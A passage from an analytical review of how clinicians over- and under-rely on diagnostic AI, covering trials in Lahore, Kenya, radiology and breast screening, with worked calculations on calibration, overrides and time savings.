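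Both figures also include three cases in which everyone received unaltered advice. If the wrong advice lowered accuracy only in the other three cases, and those were no harder than the rest, the raw loss in those three was twice as large, and top-choice accuracy would have fallen from 90.5% to about 62%. The loss must have been larger still among physicians who read the wrong advice, because some participants never consulted ChatGPT.

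### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong advice from an AI affects physicians much as any other wrong information would. They think the right response to an AI's advice depends on how accurate the physician and the AI are relative to each other, and on whether the two make different errors.

The trial can't refute the first part of this objection, because no group received the same errors from a human consultant, who might have misled physicians just as often. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* lists two groups, both with advice from ChatGPT. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, physicians were about equally accurate whether they believed the advice came from an AI or a radiologist. This favours the objection, although the advice there was a short diagnosis rather than a language model's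 argument.

Like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the trial had no group working without AI, so some of the 14-point difference may come from losing the AI's correct advice rather than from being misled by its errors. Help from AI can be substantial. In another Pakistani trial, 58 physicians reviewed six cases, and those with a language model scored 71.4% on average, against 42.6% for those without (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The 42.6% can't serve as the missing baseline, because the physicians and cases may have differed. The Lahore researchers expected trained doctors to spot the planted errors but did not measure how many of the cases participants could diagnose without AI, so it is unclear how much of the loss was due to overreliance.

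The second part of the objection is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a physician is right in 70 of 100 cases and an AI is right in 90. The AI's 10 errors might all fall among the cases that she also gets wrong, or they might all fall among cases that she gets right:

| | Errors coincide | Errors never coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 60 |
| Only the physician right | 0 | 10 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 30 |
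| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Right if she always follows the AI | 90 | 90 |
| Right if she always knows whom to believe | 90 | 100 |

If she is also wrong in every case the AI gets wrong, overriding it can only hurt her patients or make no difference. If their errors never overlap, she could correct the AI's 10 errors by overriding it, but only if she can tell those cases apart from the 30 in which she is wrong. A warning to distrust the AI would do harm in the first situation and could do more harm than good in the second.

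Physicians can also rely on a model too little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. Physicians would probably have done better on those cases by deferring to it more.

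The Lahore trial differed in that its planted errors were meant to be ones a trained doctor could catch. They therefore belong with the cases where only the physician is right and should override the model. The objection doesn't excuse the physicians who followed the wrong advice, but it does count against calling the result automation bias or concluding that physicians should generally trust language models less. One group received wrong advice in half its cases, and a policy suited to a model that is wrong half the time would be a bad one for a model that is wrong a tenth of the time.

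A related article by Rodman and Zwaan, summarised in *Human AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, argues that language models are more like "cognitive partners than fixed calculators". On this view, evaluations should test whether a physician and model together reason better than the physician alone. The Lahore trial could not measure that because no physician in it worked alone.

### Fluency taken for competence

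Massimo Ciccozzi and Francesco Branda of the Campus Bio-Medico university in Rome interpret the trial differently in a letter to NEJM AI. Branda told the Italian news agency LaPresse that physicians follow the machine because its answers sound confident. He said physicians trust a colleague based on experience and reputation, but trust the machine because it is fluent, which people mistake for competence. He added that people make the same mistake about each other, which partly supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument. But he considers the mistake more dangerous with a machine, which bears no responsibility for its answers.

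The trial can't confirm this explanation, because both groups had the same kind of ChatGPT prose to read and only the correctness of the advice varied. The explanation is still plausible, and the thyroid paragraph shows how it might work. *Augmentation or erosion?* also considers it plausible that assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. A direct test would give every physician the same wrong diagnosis and vary only the wording, for example a confident paragraph, a hesitant one and a bare label. When physicians see the explanation may also matter. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes physicians deferring especially strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before forming their own judgement.

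Ciccozzi and Branda also claim that training in AI doesn't protect physicians and can make them more vulnerable, because they feel competent and become less careful. Every participant in Lahore had the training, so the trial shows only that 20 hours of it did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. Untrained physicians might have done better or much worse. The Lahore group's next trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again recruited only AI-trained physicians.

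According to Ciccozzi, physicians with more than ten years' experience were more vulnerable than their younger colleagues. The trial's abstract doesn't support this, since it gives no results by experience. Such a comparison would also split the 22 physicians who received flawed advice into groups so small that two or three people could decide the result. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the most experienced radiologists were the least misled. Experience may have a different effect with written cases, but the claim is best treated as unconfirmed.

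### Students who answered before and after

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students, none of whom had started clinical placements, a lecture on the limits of AI and then a diagnostic case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. The second ranking was more accurate for 65 students, less accurate for 26 and equally accurate for the other 94. Students who had done worst at first improved the most.

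Of the 91 students whose accuracy changed, 26, or more than a quarter, became less accurate. It is less clear how much the chatbot caused these changes, because no group reconsidered the case without it. Students with very low first scores tend to improve on a second attempt anyway, and some of the 26 may have abandoned a good answer on their own.

Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than those whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not appear to distinguish helpful from harmful influence reliably, which they consider consistent with automation bias. The ratings don't support that conclusion. A student who drops the right diagnosis because of the chatbot, and then reports that it influenced her, has answered the question correctly. To find out whether students can recognise harmful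 influence, researchers would have to ask students whether they thought the change was an improvement.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Written cases give the physician all the relevant facts. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on language models comes from such cases, whereas a physician in a consultation is still gathering information. A wrong suggestion at that stage could also influence which questions she asks.

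*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model with real patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use a tool called AI Consult and 51 to use the same electronic records without it. As an officer typed, GPT-4o analysed the notes and showed a green signal for no concerns, yellow for minor concerns or red for critical ones. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had alerted her to a child's condition that she would have missed "on any other day". A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

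A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 of the records. The odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool. If 60% of diagnoses were appropriate without it, for example, about 72% would be appropriate with it. An earlier study of the tool in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the new result as an improvement in decisions, but part of the improvement may be only in the notes, because the panel judged what officers had written and the software let them copy its suggestions into their notes. The researchers found no significant difference in how often officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in adults or malnutrition in young children. Physicians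 don't always copy a model's suggestions. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another trial with real patients, a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of physicians who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't.

The main outcome of the Kenyan trial was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, emergency care and missed diagnoses. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic, Kawangware, contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to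 the control group. If patients at such clinics did worse for other reasons, the unadjusted comparison would make the tool look worse than it was.

The trial found no significant fall in treatment failure, but it was only large enough to detect a drop from 2% to 1%. The estimates are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. About 60% of the patients had a fever or an infection, and many infections clear up within two weeks whatever the diagnosis, which would hide some of the benefit of better diagnoses.

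The trial also provides rare evidence on reliance in working clinics. The panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' decision unjustified in 716 cases.

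Most of these unjustified decisions must have been underreliance. Even if they included all 195 cases in which officers fully followed the advice and all 82 in which the advice was neutral or worse, the other 439 would be cases in which an officer disregarded at least part of some good advice. At most 42 could have been overreliance on unsafe advice. In Lahore, the researchers made half of one group's recommendations wrong, whereas in Nairobi a red alert was usually right and officers often did not act on it.

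However, the place to look for omission errors is among green signals, not red alerts, because an officer who has made a mistake and sees green has little reason to reconsider. The panel's safety review did not cover those cases.

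## Whether accuracy alone produces appropriate trust

Clinicians can only overrely on a system that makes mistakes, so an obvious remedy is a system that makes fewer. The remedy would be even better if accuracy also took care of trust, and there is a simple argument that it does:

1. Clinicians come to trust accurate systems.
2. The trust they form in this way matches the system's accuracy.
3. Clinicians whose trust matches a system's accuracy rely on it appropriately, following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

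A hospital can't count on accurate software alone to produce appropriate trust. Clinicians tend to trust systems that perform well, but they often can't tell from experience how accurate a system is. Even those who judge its accuracy well follow some wrong outputs and reject some right ones.

### Growing agreement over blood clots

Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed 389 radiologists as a large academic health system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Their data covered 117,063 scans of patients whose doctors suspected such a clot. When the AI detected one, it moved the scan to the top of the worklist and displayed an orange alert, with a heat map over the suspicious spot. Radiologists rejected 30% of these findings in the first year. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the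 rate then levelled off.

This is roughly what one would expect if accuracy produces trust, but individual radiologists differed widely. After five years of using the AI, some still rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them, and how often they agreed with it had no clear relationship to their experience as radiologists. They all used the same platform, so its accuracy can't be the only thing that determined how much they relied on it. Resistance to algorithms is common in other settings too. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in JAMA, reports that aversion to algorithms appears in 75% of studies of algorithmic advice and is strongest among experts.

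It is harder to say whether the growing agreement matched the AI's accuracy. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or may have gradually deferred more to the system, which would be automation bias.

Rejecting 12% of the flags would be about right if 88% of them were correct. The paper cites a pooled sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86% for AI of this kind. At those rates, 88% of flags would be correct only if 54% of the scanned patients had a clot, which is implausibly high. If 15% of them did, only 53% of the flags would be correct, and radiologists who accepted 88% would be accepting many false alarms. The hospitals' system may well be more specific than the pooled average, in which case the radiologists could be right, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether they accepted too many flags.

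Follow-up scans don't settle it either. Only 3.8% of patients had another scan within 30 days. Among those whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot despite a negative AI result, the radiologist and the AI both found no clot on 54% of the follow-up scans. The original diagnosis may have been wrong, or treatment may have dissolved the clot.

Radiologists disagreed with only 2–3% of the AI's negative results, in the first year as well as later, so long experience with the system can't explain the agreement. The agreement may not reflect trust at all, because if most patients have no clot, a radiologist who ignored the AI would still agree with most of its negative results.

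### One missed cancer in 1,667 examinations

In screening, where disease is much rarer, clinicians have even less chance to learn how many cases a system misses. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 women have breast cancer and that an AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Among 10,000 women, it finds 54 of the 60 cancers and misses 6, or one in every 1,667 examinations. It also correctly clears 8,946 women, so 99.93% of its 8,952 "normal" results are right.

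Now compare this system with worse ones that have the same specificity:

| Sensitivity | Cancers missed per 10,000 women | Share of "normal" outputs that are right | Chance that 200 "normal" outputs in a row are all right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 99.93% | 87% |
| 80% | 12 | 99.87% | 76% |
| 50% | 30 | 99.67% | 51% |

When a system that misses half of all cancers gives a "normal" result, it is still right 99.67% of the time. Even if a radiologist could immediately learn whether each woman had cancer, she would have about an even chance of reviewing 200 of the system's "normal" results without finding an error. Her trust would grow almost as fast with the worst system in the table as with the best, although the worst misses five times as many cancers.

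The clinician is justified in believing this all-clear even if she doesn't know the AI's sensitivity, because nearly all of its all-clears are right. Her trust may therefore be well calibrated to the output in front of her. But the hospital also wants her to catch the AI's mistakes, and that trust gives her very little reason to look for them.

The AI misses one cancer for every 1,492 women it clears. In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 30 seconds on examinations with neither a "normal" tag nor an alert. At that pace, a radiologist would have to read all-clears for more than 12 hours, on average, to come across one missed cancer, and she might then overlook it. A radiologist who skims the all-clears isn't necessarily gullible, since she may have estimated the odds correctly and decided to spend her time elsewhere.

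### Watching for failures that hardly ever come

People who supervise automation also tend to catch a smaller share of its failures when failures are rare. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on such lapses and found that complacency, or inadequate monitoring of an automated task, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A radiologist has to dictate reports, answer the phone and decide whom to recall. After a thousand correct all-clears, she will probably give the next one less attention than a scan with an obvious mass.

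Some researchers therefore study the first failure after a long run of correct performance. In Wickens, Clegg and colleagues' *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, the automation failed either by giving incorrect advice, which the researchers link to automation bias, or by giving no advice when it should have, which they link to complacency.

A participant in a laboratory study can experience a first failure only once, because afterwards they know that the system can fail. Nearly every failure in screening resembles a first one, because the radiologist has usually seen well over a thousand correct all-clears since the last missed cancer and may never have heard about that cancer.

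Some of the benefit of a more accurate AI can disappear if radiologists become less vigilant. Suppose an AI with a sensitivity of 80% misses 12 cancers per 10,000 women, and the radiologist catches 70% of those, leaving 3.6 undetected. The hospital then buys a system with a sensitivity of 90%, which misses 6. If the radiologist still catches 70% of the misses, 1.8 cancers go undetected. If she relaxes and catches 50%, 3 do. The new system leaves patients worse off only if she catches fewer than 40%. A drop that large is conceivable, since radiologists in the eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues found far fewer of the AI's misses with it than without it. But that experiment compared having an AI with having none. To find out whether radiologists are less vigilant with a more accurate system than with a less accurate one, researchers would have to test them with both.

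In the example, the better AI does more good than harm even if the radiologist becomes considerably less careful, so this is no reason for hospitals to prefer worse software. But hospitals would be wrong to assume that the radiologist will keep catching the same share of errors, as they do if they multiply the two miss rates and present the result as the safety of the combined system.

### Telling clinicians how accurate the system is

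When clinicians can't learn a system's accuracy from experience, a mild statement about it may not be enough to prevent overreliance, as two experiments on computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms suggest. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), researchers told participants about either the benefits or the costs of CAD before they began, which had no effect on overreliance. In another experiment, the researchers gave a stronger warning about the costs along with stronger instructions, and overreliance fell.

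If a warning changes how people use the software without changing the software itself, then accuracy alone can't determine how they use it. The warning in the experiments was about CAD's fallibility in general, so the results don't show how people would respond to a specific figure, such as a sensitivity of 80% or 95%.

What people observe can also mislead them. In the experiments by Dratsch and colleagues and by Choudhury and colleagues, the AI began with a run of correct answers. This gave participants some reason to trust it, but the sample was too small and too favourable.

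Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave clinicians much better information about the AI. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, some with predictions from CheXpert, an academic deep-learning model. Beforehand, the radiologists learned how the developers had built the model, how well it detected various conditions and how it had compared with radiologists in earlier research. They also saw the AI's output for 50 example patients and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting.

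In a survey at the end, only 16% of participants thought the AI was inaccurate, and only 13% thought it was unlikely to be helpful in practice. Their good opinion was justified, because the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. These specialists also had good evidence about the system, so if trust that matches accuracy leads to appropriate reliance, they should have used it well.

### The right overall opinion and the wrong overrides

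Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's but did not significantly change their average accuracy.

A clinician can know how often an AI system is right without knowing which of its answers are right. Suppose that 88% of an AI's flags are correct and a radiologist accepts the same share of them. If she has no idea which flags are wrong and rejects 12% at random, she makes the right decision only about 79% of the time (0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12). She would do better by accepting them all, and better still if she could pick out the wrong ones. To do that, she needs information about the particular case, such as where the AI's output was uncertain or what she can observe that the AI can't detect.

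Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's probability for each condition, so the radiologists could tell confident predictions from doubtful ones. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but radiologists did worse with the AI than without it when its probability was in the middle of the range. The AI also helped when radiologists had been uncertain themselves, but they did worse with it when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

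A perfectly rational radiologist can't do worse, on average, by learning something more, since she can always ignore it. To work out what went wrong, the researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the ones that Bayes' rule would give. In slightly simplified form, their model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds before seeing the AI)

The strength of the AI's evidence is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable its output is if the patient has the condition than if the patient doesn't. An ideal reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and her own information (d), and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to what she already knows. The researchers define automation bias as giving too much weight to the AI relative to one's own information (b greater than d), and "automation neglect" as giving it too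 little (b less than d). This definition of automation bias is narrower than the usual one because it concerns only the weights, not whether the radiologist looked for other evidence.

In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a hazy patch and puts the probability of disease at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present. Its evidence might come from the same patch, in which case it tells her nothing new, or from a detail that she overlooked:

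| Probability of disease | AI reacted to the same patch | AI found something new |
|---|---|---|
| Before she sees the AI | 50% | 50% |
| Correct estimate afterwards | 50% | 80% |
| Her estimate if she treats the AI as independent (b = 1) | 80% | 80% |
| Her estimate if she also gives it half weight (b = 0.5) | 67% | 67% |

If she gives the AI half weight in both cases, she moves her estimate too far when the AI has only seen the same patch and not far enough when it has found something new. Telling her to trust it more would reduce the second error but increase the first, and telling her to trust it less would do the reverse, so no single level of trust is right for both cases.

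The researchers show that someone whose only error is giving the AI too little weight will still benefit from it. Their estimate moves in the right direction but not far enough, so whenever the AI changes their decision, the decision improves. The harm comes instead from counting the same evidence twice.

The radiologists failed even though they had something to add. An ideal combination of their readings and the AI's predictions would have been more accurate than the AI alone, with an area under the curve of 0.88 instead of 0.85. The AI had only the X-ray, while radiologists in some of the conditions also had the patient's history, which brought their estimates 4% closer to the correct diagnosis.

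The researchers defined "correct" as the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, since many of these conditions have no definitive test. The results held up under other definitions. A bigger limitation is that the participants had to learn about the model from a briefing. Radiologists who worked with it for years, and found out where it had been wrong, might learn when its evidence duplicates their own, but they would learn slowly because visible errors are rare.

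### Rejecting good advice

The experiment also shows that inappropriate reliance can mean using an AI too little, and some researchers think this is the more serious problem. In the preprint *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees to judge from head CTs whether 50 patients had bleeding inside the skull. Participants read every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the image. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice, and they tended to reject correct advice when they were very uncertain.

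This last finding is surprising, since an uncertain person has the most to gain from advice. It also differs from the chest X-ray results, in which AI helped the radiologists who were uncertain. The participants' average age was 28.5, so the group must have included few senior radiologists, and the results may not reflect how senior radiologists behave.

The title's claim also partly reflects how good the AI is. In the imaginary clinician's 100 cases, only the AI is right in 22 and only she is right in 12. If she gives way half the time when they disagree, whoever is right, she loses 11 correct diagnoses by rejecting good advice and 6 by accepting bad advice. Underreliance does nearly twice as much harm, even though she is equally likely to reject good advice and to accept bad advice. With a worse AI, one that was right alone in 12 cases and wrong alone in 22, the same behaviour would make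 overreliance more harmful. In general, a better AI creates more opportunities to reject good advice.

This kind of count also gives all errors equal weight. But a doctor who rejects a correct alarm and sends home a patient with a brain haemorrhage does far more harm than one who accepts a false alarm and orders another scan.

*AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a physician's opinion article in Hindustan Times, describes an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI performed seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. But fewer than half of the human-AI teams beat both the clinician and the AI working separately. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, which attributes the analysis to Liu and colleagues, adds that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other.

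Beating both is a demanding test, and it helps to see exactly what it requires. If the clinician has the final say, then:

team's correct diagnoses = AI's correct diagnoses + AI errors she corrects − correct AI outputs she spoils

The team is therefore more accurate than the AI alone only if the clinician corrects more of its outputs than she makes wrong. Likewise, the team is more accurate than the clinician alone only if the AI's advice corrects more of her diagnoses than it makes wrong. At least one of these conditions failed in more than half of the teams. The average gain of seven points suggests that the advice usually helped more than it harmed, so the clinicians' overrides were probably the bigger problem.

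Strong and colleagues found more positive results, with most of the studies they reviewed reporting benefits for human-AI teams. But a study can report a benefit because the team outperformed the clinician alone, even if the AI alone would have outperformed the team. The studies also usually measured short-term task performance and seldom measured patient outcomes.

The same pattern appears outside medicine. A meta-analysis of 74 studies found that, on average, people working with AI do no better than the more accurate of the two working alone. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed these studies and argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic, because the experiments paid too little attention to human learning. That criticism is reasonable for experiments in which people never find out whether the AI was right. But if clinicians need prompt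 feedback to learn which outputs to override, hospitals will need more than accurate software, and in the drug experiments by Vinas and colleagues, even seeing outcomes immediately was not enough.

### When the AI is the better diagnostician

Overriding an AI's diagnosis becomes harder to justify as AI improves. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes a system that evaluated information, ordered tests and prepared diagnoses and treatment decisions in a simulated hospital, using real patients' records. Hindustan Times reports that its diagnostic accuracy across 311 cases was 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for physicians.

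Applied to all 311 cases, these percentages give about 273 correct diagnoses for MIRA and 243 for the physicians. A physician who always adopted MIRA's diagnosis would get about 30 more patients right than she would alone. She would also repeat all 38 of its errors, including any she would have avoided.

If the physician were right as often in the 38 cases MIRA got wrong as in the rest, she would be right in about 30 of them, and MIRA would be right in about 60 cases that she got wrong. Overriding MIRA whenever they disagreed would therefore correct about 30 diagnoses but introduce about 60 errors. In practice, the cases MIRA gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too, which would leave her even fewer errors to correct.

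So if she deferred every time, she would be more accurate on average but still overrely on MIRA in as many as 30 cases. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the AI in an experiment is more accurate than the participants, they can improve just by always following it. It is then unclear why a person should be involved in the decision, except for ethical or legal reasons. The JAMA article that epocrates summarises raises the possibility that physicians' supervision sometimes makes AI less accurate.

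That conclusion would be premature for MIRA. In *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, Topol points out that the cases came with clean, complete data, whereas real patients' information is often incomplete and contradictory. He also notes that the comparison group had only four board-certified physicians. One unusually weak or strong diagnostician in a group that small could noticeably change the gap. Complete records also remove one of a physician's main advantages, the ability to notice what nobody has written down. In the chest X-ray experiment, having information that the AI's input lacked made radiologists more accurate.

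If clinicians can't reliably tell which outputs to override, hospitals could stop asking them to make that decision. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how best to divide the chest X-rays in their study between radiologists and AI, allowing for diagnostic quality and the cost of radiologists' time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see its prediction. A radiologist with AI was seldom the best choice. If the radiologists had correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgment, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with AI, so the result depends on mistakes that training might reduce.

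Dividing the cases between radiologists and the AI would prevent overreliance only in the sense that a radiologist can't follow a prediction she doesn't see. The AI would still make errors. If a hospital let the AI decide alone whenever it was confident that a scan was normal, no radiologist would see the cancers it confidently missed. That could still be the better policy if radiologists caught few of those cancers anyway, but the hospital would need to know how many they had been catching.

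## How much time diagnostic AI saves, and where the saving comes from

Leaving some cases to the AI alone would also save time, and many physicians and health organisations are hoping for relief of that kind.

### What physicians and health systems expect

The American Medical Association's (AMA) latest survey of US physicians about AI, the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, covers 1,692 physicians who answered in January and February 2026. According to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), 81% of respondents use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. They expect AI to help most with diagnostic accuracy and work efficiency, and 70% see it as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout.

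Much of the work physicians want to hand over to AI is clerical. *Physicians' greatest use for AI?* (Henry, 2025) reports an earlier AMA survey in which 57% named reducing administrative burdens as AI's biggest opportunity, while 18% named augmented physician capacity. In 2026, the most common uses were summarising medical research and documenting care. Many physicians therefore do expect efficiency, which is the first step in the suspected path to overreliance. But a doctor who hopes AI will write her notes doesn't necessarily expect it to shorten her reading of a scan.

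In breast screening, the hope is that AI will save time on diagnosis itself. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* says that several countries struggle to keep two radiologists reading every mammogram because experienced readers are scarce, and presents AI as a possible solution. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites a 44% fall in reading workload and concludes that AI-supported reading has a confirmed role in the future of screening. Eisemann and colleagues call for "urgent efforts" to bring AI into screening guidelines, and give time savings as one reason.

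### Fewer readings

The 44% figure comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10, and only those scoring 10 went to a second radiologist. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

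| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Nearly all of the saving came from skipping second readings, since only 3,800 examinations in the AI group (7.2%) scored 10. The trial counted readings but didn't measure how long they took, and radiologists might take longer over an examination when they know no colleague will check it. But the remaining readings would each have to take about 80% longer to cancel the saving, which seems unlikely.

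The quality of care held up with AI. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) presents this as a reduction, but the difference could be due to chance. The result does rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was the trial's aim.

The gain in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval, that were found at screening. Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers (about 82 versus 93, based on the rates in the table). Unless the AI group had more cancer at the start, most of the extra cancers would not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but it may also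 lead to unnecessary treatment for others.

MASAI's designers also wanted the scores to influence radiologists. Readers saw an examination's score before they began, but the software's marks on the image stayed hidden until the end of the reading. Hernström and colleagues call the intended effect a "beneficial bias", because readers who know that cancer is unlikely should raise fewer false alarms, and those who know that it is likely should miss fewer cancers. The software labelled about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. Readers were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them, so they did not simply obey the software. Without reading times, the trial can't show whether they searched the low-scoring examinations less carefully.

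The increase in cancer detection was 20% among the first 80,000 participants and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the AI and perhaps trusting it more as they saw its flags confirmed. If so, growing trust helped patients. But the apparent improvement may be chance, because the interim figure was imprecise. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives its 95% confidence interval as ranging from no increase to a 50% increase.

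Other screening protocols could bring similar savings. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, reviewed 13 studies with about a million examinations, mostly simulations on past screening data. Protocols that used AI to decide how many people read an examination generally cut initial readings by 44% to 70%, although in one American simulation the protocol dismissed only 19% of examinations. When radiologists were shown AI marks but still read every examination, the number of readings did not fall, so any saving has to come from reading each examination faster.

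### Faster readings

In PRAIM, the German study, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists using the AI viewer spent a mean of 39 seconds on examinations tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on all the others. Sossavi and colleagues mistakenly describe this as a 43% fall in median reading time, from 67 seconds to 39. Both figures are means, and they come from different examinations read with the same software. The examinations tagged "normal" may also have been easier to read.

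Even if the tag explained the whole difference, it would have saved less than MASAI's protocol. It would have saved 28 seconds on 59% of the examinations in the AI group, or about a quarter of the time radiologists would otherwise have spent reading. In the researchers' scenario where nobody reads the tagged examinations, workload falls by 56.7%, but workload here is again the number of readings, not the time spent on them. Tagged examinations take less time to read than others, so skipping them in the AI group would remove 59% of the readings but only about 46% of the reading time.

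The study's detection rates need similar care because radiologists could see the tag before they chose a viewer. Some switched to their usual software for the untagged examinations, partly because consensus conferences run more smoothly when everyone annotates the images in the same program. The control group therefore contained more of the suspicious examinations. Before adjustment, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without. The researchers then gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given the two readers and the AI's label. This widened the gap to 6.7 versus 5.7.

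That adjustment is sensible, but it accounts for more than half of the reported gain. The researchers checked for remaining bias with a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the adjustment worked. The estimated difference was 0.8% (95% confidence interval −9.9% to 11.6%), so bias could still explain a good part of the 17.6% increase in detection.

Reader experiments avoid the selection problem by giving the same radiologists the same images with and without AI. In *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time in breast tomosynthesis image interpretation*, van Winkel, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2021) had 18 radiologists read 240 examinations both ways, at least four weeks apart. Tomosynthesis turns X-rays from several angles into a stack of image slices, which takes longer to read than an ordinary mammogram. With AI, mean reading time fell from 41 to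 36 seconds per examination, and diagnostic accuracy, measured by the area under the ROC curve, rose from 0.833 to 0.863. Only 12 of the 18 were faster with AI, and the change varied widely, with one radiologist taking 42% less time and another 38% more.

*Evaluation of an artificial intelligence support system for breast cancer screening in Chinese people* (Bao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger difference, with a median reading time of 215 seconds without AI and 106 seconds with it. But 36 radiologists worked without AI and 35 others worked with it, and the two groups read different mammograms. Readings of very dense breasts, in which tumours are harder to see, made up 16% of the total without AI and 6% with it. The AI may have saved a lot of time, but this comparison doesn't show that it halved reading time.

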